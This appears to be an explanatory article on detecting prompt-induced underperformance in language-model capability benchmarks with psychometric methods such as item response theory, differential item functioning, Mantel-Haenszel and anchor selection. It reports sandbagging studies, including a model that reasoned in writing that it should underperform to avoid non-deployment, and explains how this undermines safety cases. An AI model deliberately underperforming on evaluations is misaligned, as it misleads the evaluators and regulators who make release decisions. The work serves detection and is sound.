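# Detecting context-dependent underperformance in capability evaluations with measurement-invariance methods

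## Benchmark scores, ability and underperformance that depends on context

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. For a large language model, the test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that an evaluator can mark right or wrong. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, call each question or task an item. A model's score is the share of items it gets right. The same model can score lower on the same items when the prompt gives it a role to play, uses a different tone or mentions a test. Similarly, a badly written exam question can be harder for one group of people than for another group that knows just as much. Psychometrics has methods for finding such questions, and they might also show when a prompt has lowered a language model's measured ability.

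*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on several hundred economics questions from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark, using three prompts. Each question had ten answer options. The plain prompt asked only for a letter from A to J. The second told the model to answer as a struggling undergraduate, and the third announced an evaluation and told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker. Llama-3-8B got 49.2% right under the plain prompt, 46.7% under the student prompt and 30.0% under the instruction to underperform, where blind guessing would give 10%. The 19-point drop under the instruction to underperform is too large to be due to chance, but the 2.5-point drop under the student prompt could easily be, because that prompt covered only about a third of the questions.

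The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, were the same under every prompt, so the 30% score under the last prompt does not reflect a loss of economics knowledge. The cause is known here because the experimenter wrote it into the prompt. An evaluator who had only the 30% score, and no score from a plain prompt to compare it with, could just as well read it as the accurate score of a weaker model.

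The context of a test item is everything around it that should not change what it tests, such as persona, register (how formal the wording is), framing and answer format. Ability is the unobserved quantity that the test is meant to measure. Suppression is a drop in measured ability that context causes while the model's weights stay the same. Prompt sensitivity is broader and covers any change in answers or score when someone alters a prompt without changing what it asks.

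### From a score to a claim about ability

A benchmark score is a count of answers marked correct, and turning that count into a statement about what a model can do takes several steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks these steps down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The claim that a model reasons well holds only if the earlier steps do. Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a score is evidence about what a test is meant to measure.

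Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which can add a separate difficulty. A model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong receives a zero, as does a model that cannot solve it.

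In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the verb in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents, and they spend much of the paper giving it a technical meaning. They also identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around that function, including the prompt, as background conditions of the test. On this account, a failure under one prompt is evidence about the model in those conditions, but it is evidence of a missing capability only if the model was trying, in the technical sense, under them.

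A right answer can therefore be stronger evidence of ability than a wrong answer is of inability. If a model answers a hard problem correctly and neither luck nor memorisation explains it, the model can solve that problem. A wrong answer may come from ignorance, but it may also come from a confusing format, an unhelpful role or a deliberate error.

Safety evaluations rely on the weaker kind of evidence, because the reassuring result is a low score. They test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations. Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to operate. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) discusses the "inability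 arguments" within them, which hold that a system is safe because the model is unable to do the harmful thing, and points out that strategic underperformance undermines these arguments.

Low scores have a formal role in European rules. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (in *AI Act Documents*), a signatory developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. A model with that status needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question. A test prompt that lowered the new model's scores by a few points would therefore help it qualify. However, the code asks for a wide safety margin against measurement error. Its rules for full evaluations also require developers to guard against sandbagging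 and to have enough engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower capability estimates.

Incentives probably make matters worse. A developer who wants to top a leaderboard will look for the prompt that produces the highest score. The same developer has much less reason to look for a better prompt after a low score on a weapons test, because that result is good news.

### Why a score falls

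A context can lower a score through strategy, through compliance or through sheer sensitivity to wording.

In strategic underperformance, a model does worse because of what a good result would lead to. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, a model might hide a dangerous skill to avoid more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a simple experimental example. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. They did not tell it to underperform, but it did worse than it did without the deployment condition, and it stated in its written reasoning that it needed to underperform.

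A model can also underperform without such reasoning. If it is told to play a weak student or to do badly, it may simply comply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment that measured models' baseline scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and then told them what accuracy to aim for. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible. The summary treats this as strategic concealment, but a model that aims for 40% when told to is also being obedient, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Some models do not comply. Cacioli found that the same instruction that lowered Llama-3-8B's score in economics by 19 points barely affected Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, which went from 54.6% to 54.8%.

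Incidental sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by the wording, the layout or the order of the options, with no goal or instruction behind it. Cacioli cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who reported swings of 13 to 75% when they changed only the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Scoring software can add to the effect, for instance when it looks for a single letter and the model replies with a sentence.

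Some cases do not fit neatly into one of these categories. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that careless training can cause hidden underperformance. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing openly but leave it refusing covertly. The model then does worse in certain contexts, even though no prompt told it to and it need not have reasoned about the consequences.

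The remedy depends on the cause of the underperformance. If the cause is an instruction, sensitivity to wording or a faulty parser, evaluators can delete the instruction, average over many wordings or fix the parser. But a model that underperforms deliberately may keep doing so under each new prompt, as long as it can still recognise a test.

### Sandbagging and elicitation

The word "sandbagging" has had two meanings in research on language models. Perez and colleagues used it in 2022 for a kind of flattery, in which a model gives worse answers to users who seem less educated. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) report this kind of drop in several models in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found no significant effect in the models it tested.

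The current meaning of "sandbagging" comes from a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues. *Lessons from a Chimp* credits that paper with coining the term, but Perez and colleagues used it earlier. In this sense, sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, whether the model chooses to underperform or a developer or user instructs it to. In one of van der Weij and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) told the model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, on questions that it readily answered under control instructions. The definition therefore includes some cases where the model complies with someone else's strategy, as well as the model's own scheming. It excludes the struggling student, a role that may lower the model's score without anyone intending it.

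*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a capability in a dangerous-capability test from holding back on safety work itself, such as security review or alignment research. An overseer usually has to judge such work without an answer key, so methods that start from items marked right or wrong are far better suited to detecting hidden capabilities.

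Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, further training or some other intervention. Taylor and colleagues distinguish it from detection, which aims to determine whether a model is sandbagging and fails if it flags a model that is not. Elicitation succeeds if the full ability appears, regardless of what had suppressed it.

### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every item alike. Item response theory (IRT), the standard framework behind large school assessments such as PISA, instead predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, set out its usual form, in which a single number, θ (theta), stands for the test-taker's ability. The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, which gives the probability P of a right answer as

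P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty of the item. With a high a, the item separates test-takers just below that point from those just above it. With an a near zero, strong and weak test-takers do about equally well. The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c, the chance that a test-taker of very low ability gets the item right anyway:

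P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Difficulty is now the ability at which P is halfway between c and 1. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) explains that the models are nested, so setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting every a to 1 gives the Rasch model. θ has no natural zero or unit, so analysts commonly set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 across test-takers.

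The version of IRT that suits language models depends on the items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, which ruled out the Rasch model, and a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark by one of their two criteria. But most of their items call for a free-text reply, which is scored as safe or unsafe, so there are no listed options to guess from. For a ten-option MMLU-Pro question, the guessing parameter c should be somewhere near 0.1, because a random guess is right one time in ten.

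Suppose such a question has a = 1.2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, and a model has θ = 1.5, one and a half standard deviations above the average of the models tested. Then a(θ − b) = 1.2, the fraction 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) is 0.77, and P = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.79. If a context lowers the model's measured ability by one unit, to 0.5, the fraction becomes 0.5 and P falls to 0.55. On an easier question, with b = −1 and the other values unchanged, the same drop in ability lowers P only from 0.96 to 0.87.

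The same suppression therefore lowers the chance of success by 24 percentage points on one item and about 9 on another. Leaving guessing aside, it lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.2 on both. Suppression is uniform in this sense when it lowers the log-odds by about the same amount on every item. Selective suppression is concentrated in some items or topics, as when van der Weij and colleagues' prompt asked for wrong answers only where the right ones were dangerous. It can also violate IRT's assumption of local independence, that one answer carries no information about another once θ is known. If a model is failing chemistry questions on purpose, one wrong chemistry answer makes another more likely, whatever the model's overall ability.

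Uniform suppression is hard to identify for a different reason. Ability and difficulty enter the formulas only through the difference θ − b, so the formulas predict the same answers whether a context lowers a model's ability by one unit or makes every item one unit harder. They also predict those answers for an honest model that is one unit weaker.

### Four views of the problem

Researchers could respond to a suspected drop in at least four ways. One is to treat each prompt, such as the plain prompt or the struggling-student prompt, as a group of test-takers and look for differential item functioning, where groups matched on ability differ in their chance of answering an item correctly. Another is to repair the scoring first, on the view that most prompt sensitivity comes from rigid formats and faulty parsing. Bean and colleagues want benchmark designers to test for such confounds separately.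 A third, which Taylor and colleagues favour for the short term, is to elicit the hidden ability through training or prompting instead of inferring it from a pattern of answers. A fourth is to doubt that human test theory applies at all, because it was developed on data from thousands of candidates, whereas language-model evaluations, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, have many more items and far fewer test-takers.

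## How tests of measurement invariance work

A test item is invariant when people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to. With X for the answer and θ for ability,

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

The left side is the probability of an answer given both ability and group, and the right side is the probability given ability alone. If the two sides are equal at every θ, someone's group doesn't help predict their answer once their ability is known. An item for which the equation fails has differential item functioning (DIF). Analysts usually compare groups that differ in sex, language or country. In their review *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) also allow groups that an experimenter creates by varying a condition, and a prompt could be such a condition. Analysts conventionally call the group they expect to have an advantage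 the reference group and the other the focal group.

The definition of DIF compares people of equal ability, so a difference in ability between groups, which psychometricians call "impact", is not DIF. If one class has studied a subject and another has not, the first will do better on every item even if the test is fair.

*Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology educators, shows that impact and DIF can each occur without the other, so comparing total scores is not a reliable way to detect DIF. Its first example is a 20-question test on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal conditions. The 246 men who took it averaged 12.70 and the 405 women averaged 11.92, a statistically significant difference, but three DIF methods flagged no items. The second example is a simulated test with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, built so that both groups had identical distributions of total scores.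 Two of its 20 items had DIF, and all three methods detected them.

An item that shows DIF is not necessarily unfair. In a Czech entrance examination for medical school, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Content experts attributed this to women spending more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* separates "benign" DIF, which reflects a real difference in the trait, from "adverse" DIF, which comes from the measurement process, and notes that no unambiguous quantitative method can distinguish them.

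### Uniform and nonuniform DIF

In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of a right answer are a(θ − b). Multiplying out gives aθ + d, where the intercept d equals −ab and is higher for easier items. Wallin and Huang let both a and d differ for the focal group:

log-odds (reference group) = aθ + d

log-odds (focal group) = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

The difference between the groups at a given ability is therefore δ + γθ. If γ is zero and δ is not, the difference is the same at every ability, and the item has uniform DIF. If γ is not zero, the difference changes with ability, and the DIF is nonuniform.

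For an item with a = 1, d = 0, δ = −1 and γ = 0, the chance of a right answer at θ = 0 is 50% in the reference group and 27% in the focal group. At θ = 3, the chances are 95% and 88%. The groups' log-odds differ by 1 at both values of θ, but the gap in percentage points is much smaller for the strongest test-takers.

Now suppose that δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, so that the item discriminates less sharply in the focal group. The two curves cross at θ = 0. Above that point the reference group answers correctly more often (88% to 73% at θ = 2), and below it the focal group does (27% to 12% at θ = −2). Nonuniform DIF does not always reverse the advantage within the range where most test-takers are, however. If δ were −1.5 and γ stayed at −0.5, the curves would cross at θ = −3, where there are few test-takers, and the focal group would be behind across almost the whole range.

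Uniform DIF is a property of one item across all levels of ability, so an item can have it even when every other item on the test is invariant. Uniform suppression affects every item on the test.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The oldest of the common methods needs only counts and arithmetic. Mantel and Haenszel devised it for biostatistics in 1959, and Holland and Thayer brought it to testing in the 1980s. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by total score, as a stand-in for ability, and then takes one item at a time. Within each band, the analyst counts right and wrong answers in each group. One band might look like this:

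| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 40 | 10 |
| Focal group | 25 | 25 |

The odds of a right answer are 40 to 10, or 4, in the reference group and 25 to 25, or 1, in the focal group. The odds ratio is 4 / 1 = 4. An odds ratio of 1 means the item works the same way for both groups in this band, and a value above 1 means it favours the reference group.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the odds ratio to a scale called MH D-DIF by taking its natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. Here that gives −2.35 × ln 4 ≈ −3.26. Zero means no DIF, and a negative value means the item favours the reference group.

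A real analysis pools the bands. Write A and B for the reference group's right and wrong answers in a band, C and D for the focal group's, and N for the number of test-takers in the band. The pooled odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

where each sum runs over all the bands. Suppose there is a second band of stronger test-takers, in which the reference group has 45 right and 5 wrong and the focal group has 40 right and 10 wrong. Its own odds ratio is 2.25. The top of the fraction is 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 and the bottom is 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, so α is 3.22 and MH D-DIF is −2.75.

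The significance test compares the reference group's number of right answers in each band with the number expected if both groups did equally well there. The expected numbers are 32.5 and 42.5, and the observed numbers are 40 and 45. The test statistic is the total excess, after a small correction, squared and divided by the variance of the excess. Here it is about 10.1. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would conclude that the item has DIF.

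A band can be a single total score or a wider range. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) used ten bands based on estimated ability to analyze American school tests.

The method averages over bands, so an item that favours one group at low scores and the other at high scores can have a pooled odds ratio near 1. Its accuracy also depends on how well the total score measures ability. Under the Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally, the total score contains all the information about θ in the answers. This is no longer true when discriminations differ, as Wallin and Huang point out, so people in two groups with the same total score may differ somewhat in ability even if every item is invariant.

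### Logistic regression

Logistic regression deals with the first weakness by letting the difference between groups vary with ability. For each item, the analyst fits

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, and the analyst usually substitutes a standardised total score for θ. β₀ and β₁ describe the item in the reference group. β₂ (δ above) is the focal group's shift in log-odds, and the interaction β₃ (γ above) is how much that shift changes per unit of ability.

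The analyst fits the equation twice, with and without the terms being tested, and compares how probable each version makes the observed answers. To check for nonuniform DIF, the analyst removes only the interaction. If removing it makes little difference, the analyst sets β₃ to zero and tests β₂ for uniform DIF. To check for either kind of DIF at once, the analyst tests both terms together.

Without the interaction, β₂ is comparable to the Mantel-Haenszel result, and multiplying it by 2.35 puts it on the ETS scale. A β₂ of −1.17 corresponds to the −2.75 in the example. *Checking Equity* also describes a version with a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions, though it can be harder to fit. All of these versions still have the second weakness, because they match people on a score from the test itself.

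### Multiple-group item response models

The third method estimates ability and the item parameters together, rather than using the total score as the measure of ability. It assumes that ability (θ) has a distribution in each group and finds the distributions and item parameters that best fit all the answers.

The analyst first fixes the scale, commonly by setting the reference group's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The focal group's mean and standard deviation are estimated, so the model can represent a real difference in ability. The analyst also constrains some items, called anchor items, to have the same parameters in both groups, which puts the groups on one scale. The analyst then fits one model in which the item under study also has equal parameters in both groups, and another in which its discrimination and difficulty may differ.

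The more flexible model always fits at least as well, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the log-likelihoods, which measure fit, are −5,210.4 for the equal model and −5,205.1 for the free one. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 10.6. This exceeds 5.99, the 5% threshold when two parameters are freed, so the item has significant DIF. A Wald test checks for DIF using only one model, by comparing the difference between the groups' estimated parameters with its standard error.

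The three-parameter model needs a large sample, and *Checking Equity* cites a recommendation of 500 test-takers in each group. In the homeostasis example, 246 men were too few to estimate one hard question's parameters reliably, so the analysts had to drop the question.

### Effect sizes and the A, B and C classes

With enough test-takers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Analysts therefore also report how large the DIF is, most often in three classes that ETS introduced. Maeda and Lu set out the full rules for MH D-DIF:

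| Class | Size | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | below 1 in absolute value | or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | at least 1 | significantly different from 0, but not meeting the conditions for C |
| C, large | at least 1.5 | and significantly greater than 1 in absolute value |

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates the cut-offs into odds. A value of −1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53, so if the reference group has a 50% chance of a right answer at some ability level, the focal group has just under 40%. At −1.5 the odds ratio is 1.89, and the focal group's chance is about 35%. The pooled example has a value of −2.75 and a standard error of about 0.84, so it is significantly beyond −1 and belongs in class C.

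Differences of that size are rare on carefully edited tests. Maeda and Lu analysed about 42,000 items from state assessments in English and mathematics, comparing girls with boys. About 6% of the items exceeded the threshold of 1 in either direction, and 1.2% exceeded 1.5.

Other methods have their own effect sizes, which do not always agree. Cichrová and colleagues compared 15-year-olds with 11-year-olds in a health survey of 180,553 adolescents. At an average total score, nearly 83% of the older group and 70% of the younger reported difficulty sleeping. Under existing guidelines, this difference was large DIF by the Mantel-Haenszel measure, moderate by a standardised difference in proportions, and negligible by a common measure of how much the group terms improve a logistic regression. In their simulations of uniform DIF, the usual cut-offs for the logistic regression measure classified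 only 27% of DIF items correctly. The lower cut-offs they propose raised this to 63%. A size class is therefore best read alongside the estimate it came from.

At a given ability, DIF changes the expected total score by the sum of its effects on the individual items. Effects that favour opposite groups can cancel, as they did in the simulated test with identical score distributions, and many small effects in the same direction can add up to a large one.

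### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

A parallel line of research tests invariance for a whole questionnaire at once. It grew out of factor analysis, which explains people's answers by a small number of unobserved traits. Each item has a loading, which measures how strongly answers to it depend on the trait, and an intercept, which is the expected answer of someone with an average level of the trait. Researchers fit a series of models, each holding more of these numbers equal across groups than the last.

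Configural invariance requires only that the same items measure the same number of traits in every group. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, if it fails, the groups' scores cannot be compared at all, because the test may be measuring different things in different groups.

Metric invariance also requires loadings to be equal across groups. A one-unit rise in the trait then goes with the same change in answers in each group, so researchers can compare relationships between the trait and other variables, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains. They still cannot compare averages, because one group might give higher answers than another at the same level of the trait.

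Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which removes that possibility. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* tested questionnaire answers from Poland and the United States for the three levels of invariance, and it requires scalar invariance for comparing the countries' average scores.

Right-or-wrong items have thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the point on an underlying continuous scale at which a wrong answer turns into a right one. The levels then line up with item response theory:

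| Level | Equal across groups | For right-or-wrong items | Permits comparison of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items measure which trait | one ability behind the same items | the general structure only |
| Metric | loadings | discriminations | relationships with other variables |
| Scalar | loadings and intercepts | discriminations and difficulties | average ability |

Nonuniform DIF in an item is therefore a failure of metric invariance, and uniform DIF is a failure of scalar invariance. On a multiple-choice test, the formal definition of invariance also requires equal guessing parameters, since a group that guesses better is more likely to answer correctly at the same θ.

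At each step, researchers check whether the added constraints make the model fit noticeably worse. A common rule is to reject a level of invariance if the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.01.

Full scalar invariance often fails in practice. Researchers can then test for partial invariance, in which they let the parameters of some items differ between groups and hold the rest equal. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, used this approach on American surveys that measure authoritarianism with four questions about raising children. Black respondents score higher than white respondents on these questions, but a preference for children who respect their elders may express a family norm instead of a political attitude. When Zheng allowed some questions to work differently for the two groups, the gap shrank but did not disappear.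 How far the adjusted gap can be trusted depends on which questions are held equal, and a four-question scale offers few options.

### The anchor problem

All these methods compare people of equal ability, but they estimate ability from the same items they are testing for DIF. An analyst needs a common scale for the two groups to find out which items have DIF, and needs items without DIF to build that scale.

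Anchor items are the usual way into this circle. Wallin and Huang distinguish an anchor, which is an item the analyst uses to link the groups, from an invariant item, which really does work the same way in both. An analyst can pick an anchor that is not invariant, and they show the result with five Rasch items. The first three are invariant. The fourth and fifth favour the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds, and the two groups have the same average ability. Suppose the analyst mistakenly chooses the fifth item as the only anchor:

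| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Focal group's mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True differences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| With item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The model has to account for the focal group's advantage on item 5, and it does so by attributing the advantage to ability. The focal group now seems 0.8 units more able, and the three good items seem biased against it. Both rows predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data from these five items could reveal the mistake.

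The differences between items are the same in both rows. For example, item 4 is 0.6 above item 1 in each. Some methods therefore test pairs of items, which can establish that two items behave differently relative to each other but not which of them is responsible for the difference.

In the Mantel-Haenszel method and in logistic regression, the total score serves as the anchor, so every item with DIF contaminates the matching. In Cichrová and colleagues' simulations, only 5% or 10% of the items in each simulated test had DIF. Yet with samples of 10,000 and fairly large DIF in those items, the DIF methods flagged 36% of the items that had none, where a 5% error rate would be normal. Contaminated matching is the most likely explanation. All of the false flags fell in the negligible effect-size class, which is a good reason never to rely on significance alone.

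A measure of ability from outside the test would avoid this circularity. *Checking Equity* describes a study by Noble and colleagues (2012) of six questions from a Massachusetts science test that experts had flagged as suspect. The researchers interviewed children after the test to find out what they knew. On five of the six questions, children from low-income households and children still learning English were more likely than other children to answer incorrectly, even when they had shown in the interview that they understood the science. Few testing programmes can afford to interview their candidates, so most methods use only the answers.

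### Purification and anchor-free methods

Purification starts with every item as a provisional anchor. The analyst tests each item for DIF, removes the flagged items from the matching score, recalculates everyone's score and tests again, until the set of anchors stops changing. Using more anchors links the groups more precisely but makes it more likely that at least one anchor has DIF.

The procedure can settle on a stable but wrong set of anchors. If many items have DIF, the first round of matching may be so inaccurate that the procedure removes good items and keeps bad ones. In *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call these errors swamping, when good items are wrongly flagged, and masking, when items with DIF are missed. They also object to the p-values, because each round tests items with data already used to choose the anchors and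 the calculation ignores that selection. The actual error rate may therefore differ from the nominal 5%.

Another family of methods estimates DIF for all the items at once and penalizes every departure from zero, as in LASSO regression. The penalty forces small differences to exactly zero, and the items left at zero serve as anchors. The analyst has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually by fitting the model many times.

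Chen and colleagues use a related idea but still obtain valid p-values and confidence intervals. They choose the solution with the smallest sum of absolute DIF from all those that fit the data equally well. In the five-item example, this sum is 1.4 for the true differences and 2.6 for the mistaken ones, so this rule selects the true row. For Rasch items, the rule amounts to treating the median item as free of DIF.

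The method works in that example because three of the five items are invariant. If the true differences were instead 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and we would conclude that the focal group is 0.6 units more able and that the two invariant items are biased against it. Chen and colleagues state that the method requires enough of the items to be free of DIF.

Robust scaling, which treats items with DIF as outliers, also assumes a common pattern from which those items depart. Approximate invariance does not require any item to be exactly invariant, but it assumes that most differences are small. Wallin and Huang conclude that every anchor-free method replaces an assumption about particular items with one about the overall pattern of DIF, and that the answers alone cannot justify either assumption. They list widespread DIF in one direction as an unsolved problem, and a prompt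 that makes a model worse at nearly everything would produce this kind of DIF.

The problem is harder in international school assessments, because with dozens of countries there may be no item that works the same way in all of them. *Statistical Analysis of Large-scale Item Response Data under Measurement Non-invariance* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes PISA's procedure, which first fits a model that assumes no DIF. PISA then measures how badly each item fits in each country and gives an item its own parameters in countries where the misfit exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 in 2015 and 0.12 in 2022, and the technical reports do not clearly explain the change. Ouyang and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no threshold and assumes only that most combinations of item and country are free of DIF.

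Since the choice of method matters this much, Wallin and Huang recommend running several defensible methods. If the results differ on which items have DIF or on the gap in ability, the analyst should report those differences and not just the model with the best fit.

### Multiple testing

An analyst who tests every item at the 5% level will flag some good items by chance. If no items have DIF, the expected number of false flags is two on a 40-item test and 50 on a 1,000-item benchmark. The chance of at least one false flag on the 40-item test is about 87% if the tests are independent. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the American testing company ACT, concludes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false.

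*Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of items. With 40 items, the limit is 0.00125 for the smallest p-value, 0.0025 for the second smallest, and so on. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and flags that item and all those ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags at or below 5%. The correction doesn't address false flags caused by bad anchors, because those reflect a systematic error and become more common as the sample grows.

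### Why a non-significant result does not establish invariance

Stricter thresholds also make real DIF easier to miss, and the tests already miss a good deal of it. In Cichrová and colleagues' simulations, logistic regression failed to flag 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with nonuniform DIF. These are averages over sample sizes from 100 to 10,000 and include some very small differences, so they don't give the error rate of any particular test. Most of the misses came from small samples.

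*Checking Equity* concludes from the lack of flagged items on the homeostasis test that the test is fair and that the gap between men and women is a real difference in understanding. But both groups were smaller than the 500 that the tutorial itself recommends for its most elaborate model. The data are compatible with a fair test, but also with a test that has a few moderately biased questions that the sample was too small to detect.

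The A, B and C classes can hide the same problem. Shrinking the first Mantel-Haenszel band to a fifth of its size leaves 8 right and 2 wrong in the reference group and 5 right and 5 wrong in the focal group. The odds ratio is still 4 and MH D-DIF is still −3.26, more than twice the cut-off for large DIF. But with only 20 test-takers, the difference is not statistically significant, so the rules put the item in class A, "negligible".

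A confidence interval is more informative. For the small band it runs from about −7.9 to 1.4, so the data are consistent with both very large DIF against the focal group and none at all. To argue that an item is invariant for practical purposes, an analyst would need an interval that lies entirely between −1 and 1, which takes far more data than failing to find a difference. Maeda and Lu say an ordinary DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of test-takers per group for each item.

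## The case for treating prompts as groups of test-takers

Measurement invariance can be defined for any grouping, and a prompt can define a group just as a country can. Invariance then means that a model of a given ability has the same chance of answering an item correctly under every prompt. If assigning a role or changing the layout makes some questions much harder but doesn't affect others, invariance fails. Scores under the two prompts are then no more comparable than scores from two countries whose translated exams differ in difficulty. PISA adjusts for such differences item by item, and the case for treating prompts as groups is that evaluators of language models should do the same.

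A five-point drop in total score between two prompts could come from a small loss on every question or from complete failure on one question in twenty. A group model separately estimates a shift common to all questions and each question's departure from that shift. A common shift looks like a weaker model, whereas a cluster of questions failed only under one prompt suggests that the evaluated model is avoiding a topic or that the prompt garbles those questions.

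### The 2023 proposal

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, wanted evaluators to measure constructs, the underlying abilities that explain performance across many tasks, instead of tallying results benchmark by benchmark. They recommended DIF for checking whether an item works equally well for humans and AI systems, or across AI systems. They did not propose it for comparing prompts, and most later work has compared only the kinds of groups they named. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares human learners with chatbots. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) groups models by developer and by type of access, and *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) groups them by family.

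Wang and colleagues distinguished systematic effects of prompts from random ones. A prompt that gives the model a persona might consistently raise or lower its scores. They suggested that such a prompt may activate a second construct that the test was not meant to measure, which is a validity problem. Paraphrases may raise or lower the scores of individual answers without changing the average, which is a reliability problem. In 2023 nobody knew which prompts had which kind of effect, and Wang and colleagues warned that this might differ from test to test.

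This distinction determines which prompt effects averaging can remove. Suppose that paraphrasing a prompt moves a score by up to three points in either direction, and that a persona lowers it by five. Averaging over 50 paraphrases of the persona prompt would remove nearly all of the paraphrase effect but leave the five-point drop. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats prompt variants as random only if they all measure the same construct, which requires the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. A prompt that tells a model to answer as a struggling student arguably changes the task, so it would need its own term in the analysis.

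Separating the effect of a persona from the effect of prompt wording requires varying the two independently. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions of each of four prompt components: the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. For a substantial share of items, these supposedly meaningless changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona. Personality items have no right answers, so the experiment did not measure ability, but it suggests comparing any persona effect in an ability test with the effect of rewording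 the same persona.

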